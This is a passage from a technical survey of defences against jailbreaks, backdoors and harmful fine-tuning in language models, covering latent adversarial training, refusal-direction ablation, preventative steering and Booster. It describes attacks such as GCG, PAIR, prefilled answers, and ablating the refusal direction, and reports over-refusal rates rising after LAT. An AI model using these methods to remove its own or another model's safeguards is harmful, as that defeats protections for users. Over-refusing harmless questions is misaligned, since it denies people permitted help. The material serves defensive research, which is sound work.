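Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model on harmless conversations without δ, because it could otherwise learn to refuse everything. They used ordinary training on these conversations for Llama-2. For Llama-3, they instead penalised any change from the original model's next-token probabilities, which preserved the model's abilities better.

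Latent adversarial training perturbs only the prompt's hidden states, because the search for a harmful answer and the weight update towards a refusal have only the prompt in common. A vector fitted to the fifth word of a burglary plan, for example, would have no counterpart in a refusal.

Sheshadri and colleagues found by trial that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spaced roughly evenly through the network. For jailbreaks, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. Spacing the layers this way avoids the measurements T-Vaccine uses to pick its layers, but gives no reason to think these four are the best.

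Each layer has its own bound, whereas in Vaccine all layers share one. If four layers with equal gradients shared a bound of 6, each would get a perturbation of length 3. With separate bounds, each can have the full 6. The perturbations also accumulate, because the residual stream carries the vector added at layer 8 to later layers, where the program adds more. Four vectors of length 6 that point the same way would move the hidden state by 24, even before the layers in between amplify the change. The model therefore trains against disturbances much larger than 6.

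### Perturbing the input embeddings

A related method perturbs only the *embeddings*, the vectors the model looks up for each input token before the first layer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* to reduce the computation needed to train against jailbreaks. An earlier method, R2D2, trains on real strings of tokens found with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that keeps swapping tokens at the end of a prompt until the model complies. Finding one string takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. The search over embeddings takes ten of each, because it can follow the gradient directly instead of testing one token after another.

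Each embedding may move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. The search is targeted. CAT, the first of two training methods, uses much the same losses as LAT: one term for the refusal, one against the harmful answer and one for ordinary conversations.

The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model, with probabilities P and the perturbation in place, to the original model, with probabilities P₀ and no perturbation:

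$$h=\log\frac{P(y\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(\tilde y\mid x)},\qquad L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The number h measures how much the preference for the refusal over the harmful answer has grown. The loss is smallest when h equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, the target is h = 2, where the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer is about 7.4 times its original value. Above that target, the loss rises again, which helps keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

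A complete CAPO run used 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. Training against attacks on embeddings also made models more resistant to real prompts. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr-7B model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. After CAPO training, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attack in the main comparison. These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

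CAPO gave no protection when run without any perturbation. A single-step search, as in Vaccine, protected about as well as a ten-step search, although its trade-off with general ability was slightly worse.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that models can learn to refuse requests based on their style instead of their content. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please". Their own models also did this to some extent. The harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, so a blunt tone was an easy cue to learn.

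Later work has kept the low-compute search and tried to bring it closer to real attacks. MixAT (2025) adds some token-level attacks to training while keeping a similar running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified transformer to explain why robustness to changed embeddings should carry over to changed prompts.

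### Jailbreaks and backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding perturbations with targeted LAT at four layers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding perturbation and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
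| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimised tokens (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The combination did at least as well as refusal training against every attack, but used nine times as much compute. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The table has no column for embedding perturbation alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the deeper layers. Sheshadri and colleagues did test embedding perturbation alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, where it already cut the success rate of every attack to 4.3% or less.

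An untargeted search on Llama-3 did about as well as the targeted one against most of the attacks, but much worse against GCG and against attackers who write the start of the answer. Aiming at a harmful answer therefore seems to matter only for some kinds of attack.

LAT made models refuse harmless questions more often than the original tests suggested. The Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues wrote to test for this. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that targeted LAT raised the same model's refusal rate from 10.0% to 38.4% on OR-Bench, a public benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a harder subset of OR-Bench, Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the questions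 before LAT and 99% after it. Some of LAT's success against jailbreaks may therefore come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on backdoors using five models that other researchers had trained to become harmful whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. They tried to remove each backdoor without knowing its phrase, using a standard method that trains a model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, both alone and with LAT. A separate model scored how safe the answers were. With one of the phrases in the prompt, the score was −7.0 at first, −1.3 after the standard method alone and 2.8 after the same method with LAT. Without the phrase, the LAT model scored 3.9, so most of the backdoor's effect had gone. In the least successful case, the LAT model scored 0.0 with the phrase and 3.9 without it. This is a clearer success than Casper and colleagues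 had with untargeted LAT, probably because the developer knew roughly what the backdoor did.

### Harmless training data and many directions at once

Targeted LAT also needs a lot of data. The standard version that Merzouk and colleagues used for comparison had 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones. They replaced these prompts with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, none of which is a harmful request. The model is trained to disagree with statements such as "I insult people", while the search looks for hidden states that make it agree. The search and the weight updates work as described above, with perturbations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

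After 30 rounds, almost no jailbreak succeeded against Qwen3-8B, and the model refused 66% of the harder OR-Bench questions, a far smaller share than after standard LAT. The comparison somewhat understates how well standard LAT can defend against jailbreaks, because Merzouk and colleagues stopped that training as soon as the model's general abilities began to decline.

It is less clear that the personality traits are responsible. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on shuffled answers, on irrelevant traits, and on reversed answers, which required the model to agree, for example, that it insults people. These models eventually resisted direct harmful requests too, but their general abilities were severely damaged. When each version had cut the success rate of direct requests to 5%, the main one scored at least 19% higher on a short knowledge test than any other. The choice of statements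 therefore affects how much ability the model keeps, but almost any training of this kind seems to make it comply less with harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues criticise targeted LAT for a different reason, which is that it trains against too narrow a set of failures. A search for one fixed harmful answer mostly finds ways to make the model comply directly, whereas real jailbreaks may use role-play, program code or another language. Their search has no target answer. It learns a set of vectors v₁ to v_K, adds each in turn at an early layer and measures the average shift c_k that it causes at a later layer across many harmful prompts. It then maximises the *nuclear norm* of the matrix C whose columns are these shifts, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values:

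$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\ \|C\|_*,\qquad C=[c_1,\dots,c_K],\qquad \|v_k\|=1$$

This objective rewards shifts that are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of √18, or about 4.2, while two at right angles give 6. A shift also has to be similar across prompts, or it would average out. Although the objective doesn't refer to harm, the vectors became better at making the model comply as the search went on.

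Training with many directions helped most against an attack that disguises requests as program code. On the StrongREJECT scale, rescaled to 100, the attack scored 22.3 against the original Llama-3 model, 19.2 after targeted LAT and 8.3 after training with many directions. The model trained with many directions refused 19.5% of OR-Bench prompts, about half the rate for targeted LAT, although its training data included other prompts from the same benchmark.

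Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most dissimilar directions protected as well as all 512, and both did better than a single targeted direction. This shows that the full 512 are unnecessary, but a run with 64 similar directions would test more directly whether diversity is the reason.

Other variants do not search for a harmful hidden state. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random vectors at selected layers for only 20 training steps, then blends the trained weights with the original ones to limit damage to other abilities. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) disables the hidden-state features associated with refusal, an approach close to the methods in the next section.

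### Relearning from two examples

LAT keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a perturbation, so it doesn't simulate fine-tuning. The two overlap because, as the argument for Vaccine showed, a change in one layer's weights reaches the layers above as an added vector, and targeted LAT searches for added vectors that produce the result a harmful fine-tuner wants. But the version for jailbreaks adds those vectors at the prompt's tokens, while fine-tuning also changes how the model processes every token of its answer.

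The best evidence on whether this overlap helps comes from an experiment on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with Zephyr-7B and the WMDP benchmark, which has four-option questions on potentially dangerous biology and computer security. They removed the knowledge with gradient ascent or with RMU, the method that drives hidden states towards a fixed random vector, and then repeated both with LAT. LAT searched for perturbations that made the dangerous text more probable again, so the model had to unlearn the text despite them. With RMU, LAT worked best when it applied the perturbation one layer below the layer where RMU sets its target.

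In a very small attack, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model up to 20 times on the same two texts, drawn at random from the material it was supposed to have forgotten. They tested the model after 5, 10 and 20 repetitions and kept its best score. Without LAT, relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT.

The table gives one comparison for each subject, in per cent of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

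| Method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, computer security | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, computer security | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |

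In both comparisons, the LAT model regained at least as many points as the model without LAT. It closed a smaller share of the gap because it started from a lower score. So LAT removed more of the knowledge initially, but these figures don't show that it slowed the relearning. LAT still helps against an attacker who stops after 20 repetitions, because they end up with a less knowledgeable model, but it might make little difference against one who continues.

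The LAT models also scored lower after relearning in the other two comparisons. Under gradient ascent, the computer security score was 40.0 with LAT and 42.2 without. Under RMU, the biology score was 43.0 with LAT and 50.3 without. Each figure is an average over only three runs, and none of the four differences is as large as twice its standard error. But all four are in the same direction, which is some evidence of an effect.

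For every method, the scores rose far too much for the model to have learned the subject anew from two texts, which can hardly contain the answers to a thousand varied questions. Most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, with or without LAT, and a little training on related text made it usable again.

A later comparison found no advantage for LAT. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried six attacks on the weights or hidden states. The most effective attack raised the model's score from 26% to 57% with RMU alone, and from 32% to 64% with RMU and LAT. The original model scored 70%, so the attack recovered about 70% of the lost score without LAT and 84% with it. LAT did not improve the unlearning here either, which suggests that the earlier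 gain depended on the model or the settings. Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo the leading unlearning methods. Casper and some of his colleagues on the paper had helped to develop LAT, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the result.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) paired LAT with circuit breakers in *Deep Ignorance*, perturbing six layers with four search steps per training step. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, the pair performed about as well overall as circuit breakers alone, though it resisted some prompt attacks better. With either defence, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough to restore the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The same fine-tuning did not produce that knowledge in models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained from scratch on data without texts about dangerous biology. Those models also withstood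 up to 10,000 steps of training on such texts, probably because they had never acquired the knowledge that LAT and circuit breakers leave in place.

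## Perturbing along a known direction: refusal ablation and preventative steering

Latent adversarial training (LAT) spends most of its computing time searching for a damaging change to the hidden states. A developer can skip the search if they already know a direction in which hidden states move when a model becomes unsafe. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the direction a model relies on to refuse and trains the model to refuse without it. Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait, such as malice, while a model trains on risky data, so that fitting the data requires less change in the weights toward that trait.

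### Estimating the refusal direction and projecting it out

Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the hidden states. To estimate it, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, averages the hidden states of each group at a given layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

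The dot product of r̂ with a hidden state h measures how far h extends along this *refusal direction*. Projecting the direction out, or *ablating* it, removes that part of h and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (6, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then the difference r is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). A harmful request with the hidden state (5, 5) has a component of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 along the refusal direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.8, 0.6), or (5.6, 4.2), leaves (−0.6, 0.8), whose component along that direction is 0.

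Harmless states can have a nonzero value along the direction, though. In this example they average 2.2, so ablation moves the state past a typical harmless one. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, also found a nonzero harmless average in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and setting the value to zero hurt the model's performance. When they analysed jailbreaks, they therefore set it to the harmless average, which would turn (5, 5) into (1.16, 2.12). They left this correction out of training, where it took time and made little difference. Their training pseudocode subtracts r itself, which would give (1, 2), close to the corrected version.

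The estimate probably captures more than the decision to refuse. Lee and colleagues found that models without safety training separate harmful from harmless requests almost as well as safety-trained ones, so part of the difference between the averages must reflect what the requests are about.

### ReFAT: learning to refuse without the direction

Yu and colleagues developed ReFAT after comparing four very different jailbreak methods on three models. Successful jailbreaks with all four methods moved the average hidden state roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the hidden state's value along that direction to its average for the same requests without the jailbreak, the attacks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction during training could therefore simulate many kinds of jailbreak at once.

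They also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst possible perturbation, but they have less evidence for this. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors of the same length, and the directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. But random vectors are a weak comparison, as the experiments with Vaccine showed. A proper test would use a gradient-searched perturbation of equal length.

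Training runs as follows.

1. Every four steps, the program runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the current model and recomputes the refusal direction at each layer.
2. At every step, it takes a batch of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.
3. On a random half of the steps, it removes the refusal direction from the hidden states of the harmful requests. It does this in the last three quarters of the layers, from layer 8 onwards in Llama-3-8B.
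4. It updates the weights so that the refusals and the helpful answers become more probable.

The program has to recompute the direction because training keeps changing the hidden states. Removing it on only half of the steps gave the best balance between safety on plain requests and safety under attack. Yu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless ones that sound dangerous. They went through the data once because further passes led to overfitting and more successful attacks. The finished model runs with the direction intact.

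ReFAT needs no backward pass to find its perturbation. Recomputing the direction adds an average of 16 requests per step, or half a batch of 32, so the table lists 1.5 forward passes for ReFAT. The table also shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The previous section described CAT, which trains against perturbed embeddings, and R2D2, which trains against optimised strings of tokens.

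| Training | Direct request | Optimised tokens (GCG) | Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Refusal direction removed | Knowledge test | Forward / backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 | – |
| Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 64.4 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 65.0 | 11 / 11 |
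| LAT | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 | 1.5 / 1 |

Counting both kinds of pass, ReFAT takes about a ninth of the computation of LAT and a thousandth of that of R2D2. (Yu and colleagues put the saving over R2D2 at 1,700 times, which is right for forward passes alone.)

ReFAT does well, but it isn't the best defence against every attack. Rewriting attacks succeeded least often against ReFAT, while LAT did better against optimised tokens. ReFAT's biggest lead is against removal of the refusal direction, the perturbation it trains on. The comparison with LAT is also not quite like for like, because Yu and colleagues used the model Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of training one on their own data.

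The gains were larger on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which started out weaker. Rewriting succeeded 69.7% of the time against the original Mistral-7B, 45.7% against the CAT version and 21.8% against the ReFAT version. Removing the refusal direction worked on 92.8% of requests to Gemma-7B before ReFAT and 18.8% afterwards. General ability hardly changed in any of the three models, and the Llama-3 model still answered 97.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

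Some of the optimised strings that still jailbroke the Llama-3 model made it answer in Italian or slang. The harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction came from Alpaca, which is mostly in plain English, and Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied requests.

### How latent adversarial training changes the encoding of refusal

The table shows that LAT barely protects a model against losing its refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how LAT affects that direction. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, so that removing one would matter less.

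They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed input embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each, they took the differences between hidden states on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and applied singular value decomposition, which splits the differences into perpendicular components ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. LAT had concentrated refusal in the first two components, which accounted for 54% and 20% of the variation, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained one.

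Abbas and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. They used the direction estimated from the model itself and directions estimated from the other versions.

| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
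| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

They conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to having its own refusal direction removed. But the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance, and the LAT model refused most often when they removed either of the other two directions. Removing LAT's direction reduced refusals the most in every model, probably because LAT's more concentrated encoding gives a cleaner estimate of what refusals depend on.

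The embedding-trained model looks much safer than the others in the first column, but its refusals fall from 38.1% to 13.7% when the direction comes from the LAT model. Its advantage seems to come mostly from a poor estimate of its own direction. A test that uses only one estimated direction can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

These results all come from one older model and from the untargeted form of LAT. The LAT model in Yu and colleagues' table was trained with the targeted form, and removing the refusal direction still worked on it 45.0% of the time.

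### Removing the direction at random layers and tokens

ReFAT removes the refusal direction only while the model reads the request. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which also removes it while the model writes its answer. They wanted a model that could return to refusing after it had begun to comply.

DeepRefusal estimates one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. At each step, it randomly selects layers, each with probability p, and then tokens within those layers with the same probability. It removes the direction from the hidden states of the selected tokens in those layers, which is about a quarter of all hidden states when p = 0.5. Some training examples also place the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Training took about 45 minutes on one A100 GPU.

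Xie and colleagues tried six values of p on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The middle three columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| p | Share of hidden states changed | Refusal direction removed | Request disguised as code | Optimised tokens (GCG) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
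| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Light ablation was enough to stop requests disguised as code, but the model learned to refuse without relying on the refusal direction only once p reached a value somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. A plausible explanation is that with few removals the direction survives in most places, so the model can keep relying on it. Raising p above 0.5 brought little further benefit, and the model refused many more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues settled on 0.5. Even that setting lowered the model's conversation quality score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, compared with 6.27 after refusal training on the same data.

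In the main comparison on Llama-3, removing the refusal direction succeeded 92.5% of the time against the original model, 91.0% against the LAT model and 0.2% against DeepRefusal. Circuit breakers did almost as well as DeepRefusal, at 1.2%. The results varied between models, and on Mistral-7B code-disguised requests still succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal, compared with 15.4% after circuit breakers.

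Results on Llama-2 show a limit of training against a fixed refusal direction. After DeepRefusal training, attacks that removed the original model's refusal direction never succeeded, but attacks that removed a direction estimated from the trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The model had apparently learned to refuse along a new direction instead of learning to refuse without relying on one. ReFAT recomputes the direction during training, which is meant to prevent this.

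Yet Xie and colleagues found recomputation much worse. When they updated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, attacks that removed it afterwards succeeded 75.8% of the time, and the team reported that the updated directions were unstable. Something else may also have gone wrong in that run, because attacks that write the start of the answer succeeded 76.2% of the time. On its own, training on examples with harmful openings had cut that figure to 3.0%. Yu and colleagues got 10.4% with a recomputed direction on the same base model, so it remains unclear which approach is better.

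None of these results concern harmful fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues place it outside their scope, and Yu and colleagues tested only prompts and removal of the refusal direction. A benefit is still plausible, because Cao and colleagues found that when ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, the hidden states of harmful requests move towards those of harmless ones, and removing the refusal direction roughly imitates that movement. But an attacker can also train away whatever new way of refusing the model learns. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 models, including the released ReFAT model, and none withstood the attack that worked best against it.

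### Preventative steering: supplying the trait from outside

Like ReFAT, preventative steering pushes hidden states towards the unsafe side during training. ReFAT trains the model to refuse despite the push, so training adjusts the weights to counteract it. Preventative steering instead trains on the customer's data unchanged, including the bad answers. The push already makes those answers more probable, so the weights need to change less to fit them. The provider removes the push after training.

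The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Anthropic, 2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. The model answers the same questions under an instruction to show the trait and under an opposite instruction. The vector v is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of answers, so the estimate works much like that of the refusal direction. During fine-tuning, the program adds the vector, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the hidden states at a chosen layer:

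$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as doing so lowers the loss. Suppose a customer's data include many malicious answers, which are most probable when the hidden state extends 6 units along the malice vector. The model's own weights produce 1 unit, so ordinary fine-tuning changes them until they produce about 6. If the provider adds the other 5 units during training, the total is 6 from the start and the gradient along this direction is close to zero. The weights therefore still produce 1 unit when the provider removes the added vector.

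The size of the addition matters. With only 3 units added, the weights would learn to produce 3 instead of 1, and some malice would remain. With 8 units added, training would push their output down to −2, below where it started. Real hidden states don't have a single best value for a whole dataset, but the example explains much of what experiments have found.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this explanation, using a low-rank adapter instead of a vector to supply the trait. They trained the adapter on bad behaviour alone, froze it, attached it during the main fine-tuning and then discarded it. In most of their nine test cases, the loss started lower with the adapter attached, as expected if the adapter already accounts for part of the data. A random adapter of the same size did not suppress the trait, and an adapter for an unrelated trait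 suppressed it less than the matching adapter did.

### Effects on the trait and on useful learning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested preventative steering independently in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers while adding a malice vector with a coefficient of 5. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on bad behaviour in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training area.

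| Training data | General questions, ordinary | General questions, steered | Training area, ordinary | Training area, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering reduced misalignment on general questions by an average of 96.6%, and the models gave fewer incoherent answers. It weakened the narrow bad behaviour less consistently, and hardly at all for insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues count any weakening here as a drawback, because they want customers to be able to teach a model unusual behaviour, but it would help a provider trying to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

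They also tried penalising how far hidden states moved from the original model's. At the strength they chose, this had almost no effect on misalignment, another sign that the direction of movement matters more than its size.

The malice vector mostly did not interfere with harmless learning. The model learned a made-up arithmetic as well with the vector as without it, and its score on questions in Faroese, a language in which it was initially weak, rose to 48.8%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary training. The vector did interfere with reinforcement learning, which without it raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With a malice vector at a coefficient of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a coefficient of 5 it fell to 38%. In reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it generates, and these are probably worse while the vector is distorting its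 hidden states.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi (2025) examined a more benign case, teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Facts that are new to a model are much like invented ones, so training on them can make it hallucinate more. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Training normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model answers achieved the same reduction in hallucination, but it left accuracy at 37% and damaged general knowledge, which preventative steering did not.

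A provider won't always know whether a customer's data carry an unwanted trait. Chen and Arditi therefore also steered the model while training it on sound medical answers. General knowledge hardly changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. The example predicts this drop when the provider adds more of a trait than fitting the data requires.

Steering was less effective in a later audit. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, trait scores after fine-tuning were between 89% and 100%. With steering at the largest coefficient they tried, 3, sycophancy still scored between 28% and 76%, and hallucination between 70% and 95%. They added the vector at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer,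 so the total steering may have been too weak for data that showed the trait so strongly.

Other ways of supplying the trait may work better. Riché and colleagues tested a version of their adapter that learns when to apply itself. On average across their nine cases, it preserved about as much of the wanted behaviour as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted behaviour, though the confidence intervals were wide. Kaczér and colleagues preferred not to supply the trait at all. Mixing in 5% of carefully selected safe examples cut general misalignment by 94.3%, and the model still learned the narrow task.

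### Side effects on refusals, and the need to control training

Most of these tests measure a trait and general knowledge, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Tang and colleagues did measure refusals, and in their tests training on the hallucination data accidentally weakened them. Harmful requests then succeeded 61% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Adding the hallucination vector during training reduced the success rate from 61% to 22% on Llama, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% on two Qwen models.

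Steering protected refusals far better than it suppressed hallucination, possibly because the hallucination vector contrasts confident answers with admissions of ignorance, which resemble refusals. Adding the vector during fine-tuning may make the model more willing to answer in general, so the weights don't need to learn this. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control.

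The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while unsafe compliance on another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, unsafe compliance on that second benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a provider who checked only those would have missed every change in refusals.

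Preventative steering works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning. A provider can add the steering vector during a customer's training job and remove it before handing over the model. Computing the vector takes less than an hour on one processor for the models that Kaczér and colleagues used. An attacker who has downloaded the weights will train without it. The provider also has to choose the trait in advance, and a vector for malice may do little against data that teach a model to answer dangerous questions politely.

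Security Vectors, an older method introduced in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), do target such data directly. They are the add-on weights that Rosati and colleagues later compared with RepNoise. Like preventative steering, they supply the unwanted behaviour only during fine-tuning, and training them took just 100 harmful examples. Even after fine-tuning on a large harmful dataset, the model was about as safe as the original once the vectors were switched off. It could also still learn a new task from data that included harmful examples.

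However, this protection mostly failed at the highest learning rate in the tests by Rosati and colleagues, though a provider could disallow that rate. The add-on weights had probably learned only part of what could be learned from the data, and faster training let the model learn the rest.

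## Simulating the attack on the weights instead: Booster, TAR, PATCHER and a hybrid

Vaccine, latent adversarial training and refusal ablation all imitate an attack by changing hidden states, but someone who fine-tunes a model changes its weights. The added vector only approximates the effect of a weight change. In each layer, a single weight change determines how the hidden states of all the tokens shift. Vaccine computes a separate vector for every token, so it may use part of its perturbation bound on combinations of shifts that no small weight change would produce.

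Some researchers therefore simulate the attack directly. They fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measure the damage, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. Each simulated step needs its own forward and backward pass, so compute limits how many steps a developer can simulate, and these methods differ mainly in that number. The next section discusses whether robustness to changed hidden states carries over to changed weights.

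### Booster: penalising the progress of one harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step of the attack. They got the idea by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone and, separately, on film reviews alone. The harmful examples raised the harmful score and lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including answers it had not trained on. The film reviews did neither. They concluded that steps along the harmful gradient break the safety training. This conclusion nearly restates the attack, because training on harmful answers is meant to lower the loss on them. But it gave them something a developer can measure before release, namely how far one harmful step lowers that loss.

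Write L_safe for the loss on refusals, L_harm for the loss on harmful answers, and g for the gradient of L_harm at the current weights w. Booster solves

$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{safe}}(w)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(w)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the drop in harmful loss after a simulated step of length α, and λ sets how heavily Booster penalises that drop. Each update works as follows.

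1. The program computes the gradient of the safety loss on a batch of harmful prompts with refusals.
2. It computes g on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers.
3. It moves the weights a distance α against g, as an attacker's first step would, and computes the harmful gradient again on the same batch.
4. It restores the weights and subtracts the second harmful gradient from the first. It multiplies the difference by λ, adds the safety gradient, and passes the sum to the optimiser.

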